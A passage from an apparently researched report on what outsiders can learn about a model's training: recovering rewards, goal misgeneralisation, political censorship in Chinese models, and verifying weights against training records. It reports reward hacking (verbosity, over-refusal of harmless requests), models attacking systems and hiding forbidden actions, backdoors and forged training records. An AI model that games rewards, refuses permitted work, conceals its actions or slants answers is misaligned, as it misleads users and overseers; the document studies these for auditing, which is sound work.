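Neither change affects which ways of behaving earn more reward overall, so an observer who can't recover the exact reward can still recover how it ranks them. The observer can't do this if the agent always takes the best action, as a fully trained model would if the developer had left out the penalty. Two rewards with the same best action then lead to the same behavior, even if they score all the other actions differently. One might score recommending the second-best supplier slightly below the best answer, while the other gives it the lowest score possible.

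The encouraging result also holds only in the setting where the observer watched the agent. Suppose a model can send suppliers an automated query, and half the queries get a reply. One reward gives zero points for every query, while another gives a million points for a reply and subtracts a million for no reply. Both average zero points per query, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the reply rate rises to 51%, a query still earns nothing under the first reward but averages 20,000 points under the second, and a model trained on the second would send as many as it could.

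Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure allows if the chances of different outcomes change at all, or if the agent starts to weigh later rewards differently from immediate ones. These are worst cases, and no sensible developer would use the million-point reward. But they rule out a guarantee that two such rewards will stay close when conditions change, and people will constantly use a publicly sold model in conditions that its training did not include.

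An observer can also be wrong about how the reward led to the behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that the observer still gets the ranking right if the only mistake is in the equivalent of *β*, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. Identifying just the best action requires much weaker assumptions. The observer can do so whenever the agent chooses that action most often and every other action occasionally.

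More data doesn't remove the ambiguity. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as length or politeness, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error of an estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples would make the typical error about ten times smaller. But the estimate approaches the reward that best fits the behaviour, which need not be the one the developer used.

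In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" to mean the rewards that fit the evidence. They criticise most existing methods for picking one member arbitrarily and treating it as the true reward. They propose choosing the conclusion whose worst possible harm, across all the rewards in the set, is smallest. If even that conclusion could be badly wrong, the only remedies are to gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

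The company can get more evidence by running more tests. If K3's answers fit both a reward for choosing the cheapest supplier and a reward for choosing Acme, testing it on bids where Acme is expensive would settle which reward it acts as if it were maximising. That matters more to a buyer than what the developer's scoring code contained.

### Attempts on language models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the opacity of learned rewards a key limitation of current training methods and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one way to study these rewards. Researchers have tried this on models they trained themselves, so that they could compare the recovered reward with the real one.

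*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to recover the reward a model was trained on. They trained two tiny Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired toxic sentences from before this training with non-toxic ones from after it. They represented the recovered reward as a single layer of weights on top of a frozen language model, and adjusted that layer until it scored the non-toxic sentence in each pair higher by a clear margin.

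The reward recovered from the smaller model correctly classified 84.15% of 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, and the reward recovered from the larger model correctly classified 88.52%. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train fresh models. For the 70-million-weight model, the original training had lowered the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts from 12.38% to 6.71%, and training on the recovered reward lowered it to 6.15%.

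These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the method recovered the original reward. The researchers measured accuracy against toxicity labels, not against the original reward's scores. Both recovered rewards were more accurate than the original, whereas a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes. The method probably learned to recognise toxic sentences from examples the researchers had already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. An auditor who doesn't know what a developer rewarded couldn't sort the examples this way.

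The experiment also shows partial identifiability in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the recovered reward for the smaller model, one after each pass of training. Eight classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others gave large rewards to harmless ones. The researchers welcome this variety because it lets a developer choose a reward that suits the task. But an outsider trying to establish what the developer did has no way to choose between the eight.

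Beigi and colleagues' IR3, published in February 2026, is a more convincing test because it compares the recovered scores with the true ones. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B against each of five existing reward models, which score answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. They then tested whether IR3 could recover each reward from the model's answers before and after training.

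For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. A separate network, *R*, gives every answer a score and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. It gives answer *i* the probability

exp(*R*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*R*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all five answers. The best way to win this guessing game is to give high scores to answers that training made more likely. The ideal score is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt, which is the reward divided by *β*. The network learns this without calculating *Z*(*x*) or any of the models' probabilities.

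The rank correlation between recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. The recovered and true rewards scored the same answer higher in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model on each recovered reward and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the model trained on the true reward. The new models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each side equally often.

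This is good evidence that the equation is useful when its assumptions hold. But the recovered reward disagreed with the true one on about one pair in seven, and many of those pairs were presumably close calls. A reward that favoured the supplier Acme only when two bids were nearly equal would affect pairs like these, so we could easily miss that preference among the errors.

A score alone doesn't show what earned it, so Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break each score into contributions from separate features. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model scores well through a shortcut instead of a better answer. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 suspicious features, which they grouped into wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging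 phrases. These features evidently captured much of what was wrong with this model, because retraining it with a penalty on them cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it still refused harmful requests about as often as before.

However, the researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the reward hacking to find the suspicious features. They acknowledge that this limits the method to problems someone has already thought of. The company could collect answers in which K3 wrongly recommends Acme and look for features that are unusually strong in them, but only if it already suspected that K3 favored Acme.

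IR3 needs only answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, so in principle it would work on a closed model. But companies that sell access to closed models rarely let customers query the earlier version. An open-weight release is more helpful only if it includes that version.

### Rewarded goals and learned goals

Suppose the company did obtain K3's reward and found that it was a simple program that gave a point for choosing the bid with the lowest total cost. This would clear the developer of rewarding favouritism, but K3 could still favour Acme. If Acme had the cheapest bid in nearly every training example, "choose the cheapest" and "choose Acme" would have earned almost the same number of points, and K3 could have learned either.

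Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a model learns a goal that earned high reward in training but differs from the one the developer meant to reward. This can happen even when the reward is well designed. In the Acme example, the developer scored the right thing, and a reviewer who checked every line of the scoring program would find no fault in it. A badly designed reward is a separate problem, as when a developer rewards length and gets long-winded answers.

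Developers face this problem even when they know exactly how they trained a model. In May 2026, Anthropic described an attempt to stop models from misbehaving in a test built around ethical dilemmas. Training a model to behave well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. The model had apparently learned how to act in that kind of scenario rather than a general disposition to behave well. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing many of them. Training on documents about Claude's intended values, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved the model's conduct much more broadly, although these texts looked nothing like the test.

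In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate why Claude and other models have done things their developers did not want, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic has Claude's reward code, training data and earlier checkpoints, so it would hardly need to study activations if the reward explained everything Claude does.

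Some of a model's traits may have little to do with reward. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a human-like manner seems to be the default for AI assistants, and the company writes that it would not know how to train an assistant without one. If a trait was present before reinforcement learning and the reward neither strengthened nor weakened it, it would look like the middle row of the earlier table. The calculation would give it a reward of zero, even if it strongly affected the model's choices.

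Knowing the reward would still be useful. Beigi and colleagues' retrained models closely matched the originals, so the reward is a good guide to what a model will do on prompts like those used in training. It would also help testers decide where to look. A company that knew K3 had earned points for low cost would know to look for hidden quality problems and for suppliers that were always cheap in the past. But when use differs from training, the reward doesn't show which of several goals the model learned, and the only way to find out is to observe the model's behaviour in the new situation.

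### Published statements of intended values

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic says that the document plays a crucial role in training and that all its other guidance should be consistent with it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about where it doesn't.

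A developer's published statement of how its model should behave gives testers a standard. If a model recommends its developer's products whenever two options are equally good, a test can show the pattern but not whether the developer intended it. If the developer has published a rule against self-promotion, the pattern is a failure by the developer's own account, and customers can demand an explanation. A detailed statement also suggests cases to test, especially where two of its principles conflict.

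A statement about a developer's models may not cover all of them. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access Claude models, and says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Only the smaller Apertus model had a training stage dedicated to the Apertus charter. Outsiders know this from the developers' documentation, not from analysing the weights.

Researchers can't confirm from a model's weights that its developer followed its published statement of values in training, partly because a developer can use such a document in several ways. It can train the model on the text, have a judge model score answers against it, or give it to the people who write example answers. It can also publish the document and train on something else that leads to similar behaviour. Most of these statements include honesty, helpfulness and care, which developers would reward anyway, so a model's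 good behaviour in ordinary conversations is only weak evidence for any of these possibilities.

Bad behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Suppose Moonshot AI had published a rule that K3 must treat suppliers impartially, and K3 favoured Acme. The company could prove from K3's answers that the model broke the rule, but it couldn't tell whether Moonshot AI had ignored the rule or had scored every answer by it and still ended up with a model that learned something else.

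Even if K3 could recite the rule word for word, the rule might have come from a web page in its pretraining data and never have been used to score an answer.

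## Undisclosed post-training: the case of political censorship

Chinese developers work under published rules about what their models may say, but they rarely publish how they train the models to follow those rules. Political censorship is therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn about undisclosed post-training. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose AI services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing them.

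For the company comparing suppliers, Kimi K3 might leave a risk out of its memo because the subject is politically sensitive, such as when a bidder is based in Taiwan or buys cotton from Xinjiang.

### Measuring refusals and slant

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

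Most of those models date from 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested newer ones by measuring how many Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points their answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this earlier Moonshot model's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. The two reports' scores are not comparable because CAISI expanded its questions between them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

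*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 72 lawful, non-violent political requests, each set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. As in the company's supplier test, only the names changed, in this case the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models, which included Kimi K2.6, were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the people being organised supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

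Comparing whole groups of models gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues calculated how much more often each group refused political requests than similarly harmful non-political ones, then subtracted the American figure from the Chinese one, which left a gap of 18.4 percentage points. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a gap at least as large, so *p* = 17/70 = 0.243. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap fell to −0.9 points. The place-name test is more convincing because it compares each model with itself, so it depends much less on which American models the researchers chose.

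### Slant in Western models

CAISI's score can detect agreement with the Chinese government but not with any other. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a measure that doesn't specify a political direction. A model's score on a question is the average distance between the embedding of its answer and those of the other models' answers:

*δ* = mean( 1 − cos(*e*, *e*′) )

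Here *e* is the vector for the model's own answer and *e*′ is the vector for another model's. The researchers average *δ* over many questions and separately have a judge model rate the answers for evasiveness and slant.

On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot stood out clearly from the other models, while the open Llama 4 weights did not. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, no model stood out. That is only weak evidence that the models were neutral about American politics, because most of them were Western and the method cannot detect a slant they all share.

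*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that Taiwan is a de facto independent nation. Ten complied with these almost as often as with other political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83%) than with harmless political ones (70%), which the paper attributes to Claude's general caution about politics.

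### Separating the app from the weights

DeepSeek's official app applies separate filters to its R1 model's answers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), these filters run on DeepSeek's servers and can interrupt or overwrite an answer about, for example, the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A test that runs R1 from its weights avoids these filters.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the censorship persisted in local copies, so at least part of it was in the weights. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, excluding any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of the collected questions and refused the rest outright. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers.

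On 100 questions about China, Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that R1 stood out when they used DeepSeek's own service but not when they used a copy hosted by Amazon. This may conflict less with Naseh and colleagues' results than it appears to. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum had GPT-4o write theirs and looked at typical answers, so occasional censorship could have been lost in averaging. Amazon may also have used a different system prompt or chat template. Anyone with enough hardware could settle this by running both sets of questions on the same weight file and recording the exact prompts.

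The company has the same problem with K3. In *InfoOps Bench*, Moonshot's paid interface itself blocked 55 of 200 prompts. If the company tested K3 only through that interface, it would measure the filter along with the model.

### Facts that censored models leave out

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models give poor answers on subjects such as Tiananmen because they never learned the facts. They prepared 90 questions on subjects including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, along with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, it mentioned 73%.

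The fine-tuning examples contained none of the missing facts, so the facts must already have been in the weights. The exact percentages apply only to these questions, which the researchers chose because Qwen3 answered them badly. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the model more truthful, so some of the improvement may have come from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

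Qwen3 could also recognise many of its own false answers. When the researchers asked it to judge its answers, presented as another model's, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate for the smaller model and somewhat less accurate for the larger one. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of examples in which the model made the same statement, but the user had told it to give accurate information in one and false information in the other.

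Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside DeepSeek's models. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) identifies one direction in the activations linked to refusing or complying, and another linked to skipping the written reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that skipping the reasoning was strongly correlated with some kinds of refusal but had little effect by itself. When the researchers forced a 70-billion-weight version of R1 to skip its reasoning, the model refused only 3 of 100 queries. R1 sometimes reasons about a sensitive subject and then leaves it out of its answer. On the 99 most heavily censored topics in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), R1's reasoning nearly always contained many more of the relevant keywords than its answer did.

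Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different companies, so they didn't need an earlier version of either. Their crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model alone. In Qwen3-8B, they found a direction they call "CCP alignment". Adding this direction produced propaganda about Tiananmen, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a direction for American exceptionalism, and adding it turned a balanced answer into one that strongly asserted American superiority.

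The evidence about Llama is weaker, because subtracting its direction had no clear effect. Earlier research had also led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political directions, which helped their search. Most of the directions reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

### What retraining changed

Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues ran this model and several other models related to R1 on the same 10,030 questions.

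| Model | Share of answers censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100%, because the researchers kept only questions it censored |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776 | 0% |

Removing the censorship did not guarantee accuracy. Naseh and colleagues obtained uncensored answers from the original R1, and GPT-4.1 judged these more accurate than R1-1776's in 58% of comparisons. One of R1-1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the Tiananmen protests. Casademunt and colleagues cite work that found party-aligned refusals even in "decensored" models, and none of the methods they tested removed every false answer.

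Researchers disagree about whether the censorship carries over into other products. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a study by CTGT, which sells distilled models (models trained on another model's answers). CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested it on 152 pairs of prompts, one about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Judge models from four AI companies scored the answers, and the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. The study covered only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. In contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove content that guides opinion in the party's favour.

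Both findings could be true. A new model trained on DeepSeek's answers learns only from those answers, whereas a model adapted from a Chinese one starts with all of its weights. Slant may also be harder to remove than refusals, since a model can answer every question and still follow the official account. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusals to slanted answers in models that work with images.

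### Possible origins of the censorship

Decades of censorship have removed a great deal from Chinese web text, which could explain some of this behaviour. But missing text can't explain why Qwen3 left out facts that it could produce after unrelated training. Pretraining could still have taught it a slant. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, even though Western companies don't have to follow Beijing's line.

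Pan and Xu tested how much of the refusal pretraining text could explain. If it were the main cause, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or poor ability can't fully explain the refusals either. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores of 26% in Chinese and 7% in English are consistent with either pretraining on slanted Chinese web pages or post-training that dealt with these subjects mainly in Chinese.

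R1's stock phrases suggest that it learned them from example answers, and very few examples would have been enough. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. Ten examples with an identical refusal produced a censorship rate of 98.5%. Since Qwen is itself a Chinese model, the examples may have strengthened a tendency it already had. However, Arbabi and Kerschbaum saw a similar shift when they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on answers from DeepSeek's service. Example answers could therefore have produced R1's behaviour, but neither experiment shows that DeepSeek used them this way.

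A reward could have had the same effect, for example if a judge model gave its highest scores to answers that repeated the official line. The difference between V3 and R1 in the table may not reflect anything DeepSeek did between the two models, because Naseh and colleagues chose the questions that R1 censored, and almost any other model would look less censored on them. A fair comparison would choose the questions without testing either model first. Even then, a difference could come from example answers or from the reward, since DeepSeek used both in training R1. To tell which, an outsider would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

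A model can also learn the behaviour from another model's output. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek states that it pretrained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers are an unlikely source of refusals to discuss Tiananmen, but a Chinese model's answers could reach a later model in the same way. Casademunt and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Ordinary chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful, but the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made it less truthful.

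Censorship is hard to trace to a teacher model when the student was already censored. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a CCP alignment direction in a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on R1's answers. Qwen3-8B already had such a direction, so the result can't show whether training on R1's answers contributed to it.

The published tests can show whether censorship comes from a filter in the app or from the model's weights, and whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or leaves it out. None of them shows whether the censorship in DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Moonshot's models came from example answers, a reward or another model's output, and it could easily have come from all three.

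### Sensitive words and insecure code

Some researchers suspect that political training also affects work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that about 19% of R1's code in CrowdStrike's tests was insecure.

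Sabotage is one possible explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, R1 can stop reasoning step by step when part of a prompt touches on a sensitive subject, and code written without that reasoning may well be worse. In an experiment by Naseh and colleagues, the model also skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics as they added more censored answers about Taiwan.

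The damage could also be a broader side effect of training, like the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced with insecure code. It may also have little to do with China, since any irrelevant detail in a programming request might distract a model. Researchers could test these explanations by giving R1 the same programming tasks with different political subjects, some sensitive in China and others sensitive elsewhere, and recording how much it reasons. If the extra flaws appeared only when R1 skipped its reasoning, the case for sabotage would be much weaker.

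### Intent

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour would not show what its developer intended. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Presumably no one at DeepSeek wanted to stop tourists from visiting the wall. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer who fears punishment for allowing too much has good reason to block more than the state requires. A model trained by a company that fears punishment could therefore behave much like one trained by a company that shares the government's aims.

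ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often in Pan and Xu's study, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This timing suggests that regulation caused the censorship, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu state that they have not shown that regulation was the cause.

Documents are better evidence of intent. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator said that BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and that other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The report, which came from a government website, is direct evidence that at least one developer changed its data under official pressure. If K3's memos played down the strengths of a Taiwanese supplier, the company running K3 could prove it on its own machine, but it would need Moonshot AI's records or staff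 to find out whether anyone intended it.

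## Checking weights against the developer's account of training

Even if Moonshot AI opened its records and they contained no training example that favoured a supplier, the company using K3 would still be trusting Moonshot AI's claims that K3's weights came from the training in those records and that it had declared any other model it built on. If the company rented K3 from a hosting service, it would also be trusting the host to run the weights that Moonshot AI published.

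### Why retraining gives different weights

Even an honest developer would fail the obvious check, which is to follow the developer's recipe and compare the result with the published weights. Chips round numbers differently, which can change a model's answers. In training, these differences build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Chips from different makers draw different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the training examples when the number of chips changes. Most training software has a "deterministic mode", but it guarantees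 the same result only on the same machine.

A sceptic who could afford to retrain K3 would get different weights even if Moonshot AI had told the truth about how it trained the model. The difference might come from rounding, or from a few hundred examples that Moonshot AI left out of its records.

### What fully open models leave to trust

Zingg and colleagues argue that this is why publishing everything is less useful for a language model than for a program. The table shows their comparison.

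| Question | Open-source program | Fully open language model |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider rebuild it and compare? | Often, cheaply and bit by bit | Not in practice |
| Can a reviewer tell from the source what it will do? | Largely, if the code is well written | No |
| Can someone fix a fault? | Usually, by changing a few lines | Fine-tuning is unreliable and sometimes only hides the fault |
| What do users still take on trust? | The build tools, the components from other projects and the quality of the review | That the weights came from the published data and code, that the data contain no hidden backdoor, and that any closed models used in development were sound |

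A programmer whose published source code doesn't match the shipped program is therefore much more likely to be caught than an AI developer whose published training data doesn't match the shipped model. Even if someone found a backdoor in the published data, the AI developer could say it came from web pages that someone else had poisoned.

Some people argue that openness encourages honesty because even a small risk of detection may deter a developer from lying. Zingg and colleagues doubt that it deters much when detection is so unlikely. Their argument is about deliberate deception and applies less to carelessness, which is probably more common and which published data can expose.

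A complete check would be hard even for an ordinary fully open release. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 3 billion weights that the chipmaker AMD released with its data and code. They ran the second stage of pretraining three times with different random seeds and merged the results, so a sceptic would have to reproduce all three runs. They also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data are not public, to help generate 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems.

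### Training records, proofs and protected hardware

Researchers have proposed several ways to check training without repeating all of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which examples it used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples, and compares its own weights *θ*′ with the next saved checkpoint *θ*. The verifier accepts the step if

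‖*θ*′ − *θ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and *ε* is a tolerance for rounding differences.

A dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance to fake a training record. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) shows how to do this with a fraction of the computation earlier fakes needed. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works. A fake record can also misstate which examples were used in training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if the same weights had two valid records, one with a document and one without it, nobody could tell whether the developer had used that document. Moonshot AI could in principle leave a supplier's brochures out of K3's training record this way.

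A zero-knowledge proof needs no such tolerance. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the private numbers involved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an output, that every training step followed the declared rules, or that training had some narrower property. The company would want a proof of every step, but producing one would take too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 80,000 steps would take more than two years to prove, and each step of a large language model would take far longer.

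Liang and colleagues prove something easier, a model's score on a test. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. This order prevents the developer from training on the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method is useful for closed models, but it adds little for K3, since anyone with the hardware can run the test on the public weights. It also doesn't show how the developer produced the weights.

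Developers can also train a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its operator can't read or alter. As Zingg and colleagues explain, the hardware computes a hash of the training code when the code starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. The training code then adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone with the published data, code and weights can compute the same hashes and compare them.

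Researchers call this attested training, and it replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chipmaker. So far it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. Most available protected environments run on ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers them too slow to train a large model. This may change, because NVIDIA now extends the protection to its AI chips and the links between them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chipmakers have been trading resistance to physical attacks for speed. A developer with its own data centre has physical access to the chips, so its signed report would be more convincing if it had rented them from a cloud company.

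*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that combines signed records with random checks. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data, and replays a random 1% of updates to see whether the results match. With this system, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long. If Moonshot AI had trained K3 this way, the company could ask whether a particular brochure was in the data without seeing the rest. A reliable "no" would be very valuable because the weights alone can never provide one.

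In tests that spread undeclared data evenly through training, Liu and Sharma's system detected harmful amounts almost every time. A developer who concentrated the data in a few updates might be harder to catch. If a developer falsifies *k* updates and the system replays a random 1% of all updates, the chance that it replays none of the false ones is 0.99*ᵏ*. That is about 5% for 300 false updates, but 99% for one. A single update can contain hundreds of documents, though their effect might not survive the rest of training. The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or imitate this program.

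### OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn made training exactly repeatable. On every chip, their library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same fixed order, rounds multiplication and addition separately, and treats the tiniest numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on the type of chip. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the list of data files.

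They used it to train OPEN-1B, a base model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days of computing on 48 H100 chips. Gensyn has released the weights, the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for each step and a program for auditing steps.

To check step 10,001, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 10,000 and rebuilds the next batch of text, about 4.7 million tokens. The training cluster split this batch among its 48 chips. The auditor's machine processes the 48 shares one at a time, adds up the resulting adjustments in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights, and hashes the result. If even one bit of the weights differs from the published run, the hash will differ too.

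This check works on NVIDIA chips, Apple computers and ordinary processors. Judging by the speeds in the paper, one step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes and the whole run nearly two and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to share the work. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart the team did similar checks itself by repeating some steps and comparing their hashes with the earlier ones.

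Exact repetition made training about five times slower than standard software on the same cluster. The team reduced the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, but this made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. The cost also limited how much data the team could use. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as many tokens. K3 has about 1,700 times as many weights as OPEN-1B, and few developers would accept a fivefold increase in the cost of training a model that large.

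OPEN-1B is still the best evidence that outsiders can check a published recipe against a language model's weights. But the audit covers only pretraining. Gensyn has not shown that the audit works for training on example answers, preference training or reinforcement learning, which matter most for a model's values. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors rely on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's work. A correct step is no evidence about steps that nobody has replayed. If only one step is false, an auditor who checks 100 random steps has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

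A complete audit would establish what text the model was trained on, but not what the model learned from it. If someone had planted a backdoor in the public web pages that make up most of the data, every replay of the training would reproduce it exactly. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an audit makes it certain which biases may be present in the model.

### Finding an undeclared ancestor

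A developer may also have started from someone else's weights without saying so. On Hugging Face, naming a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) found that over 60% of the models there have no declared parent.

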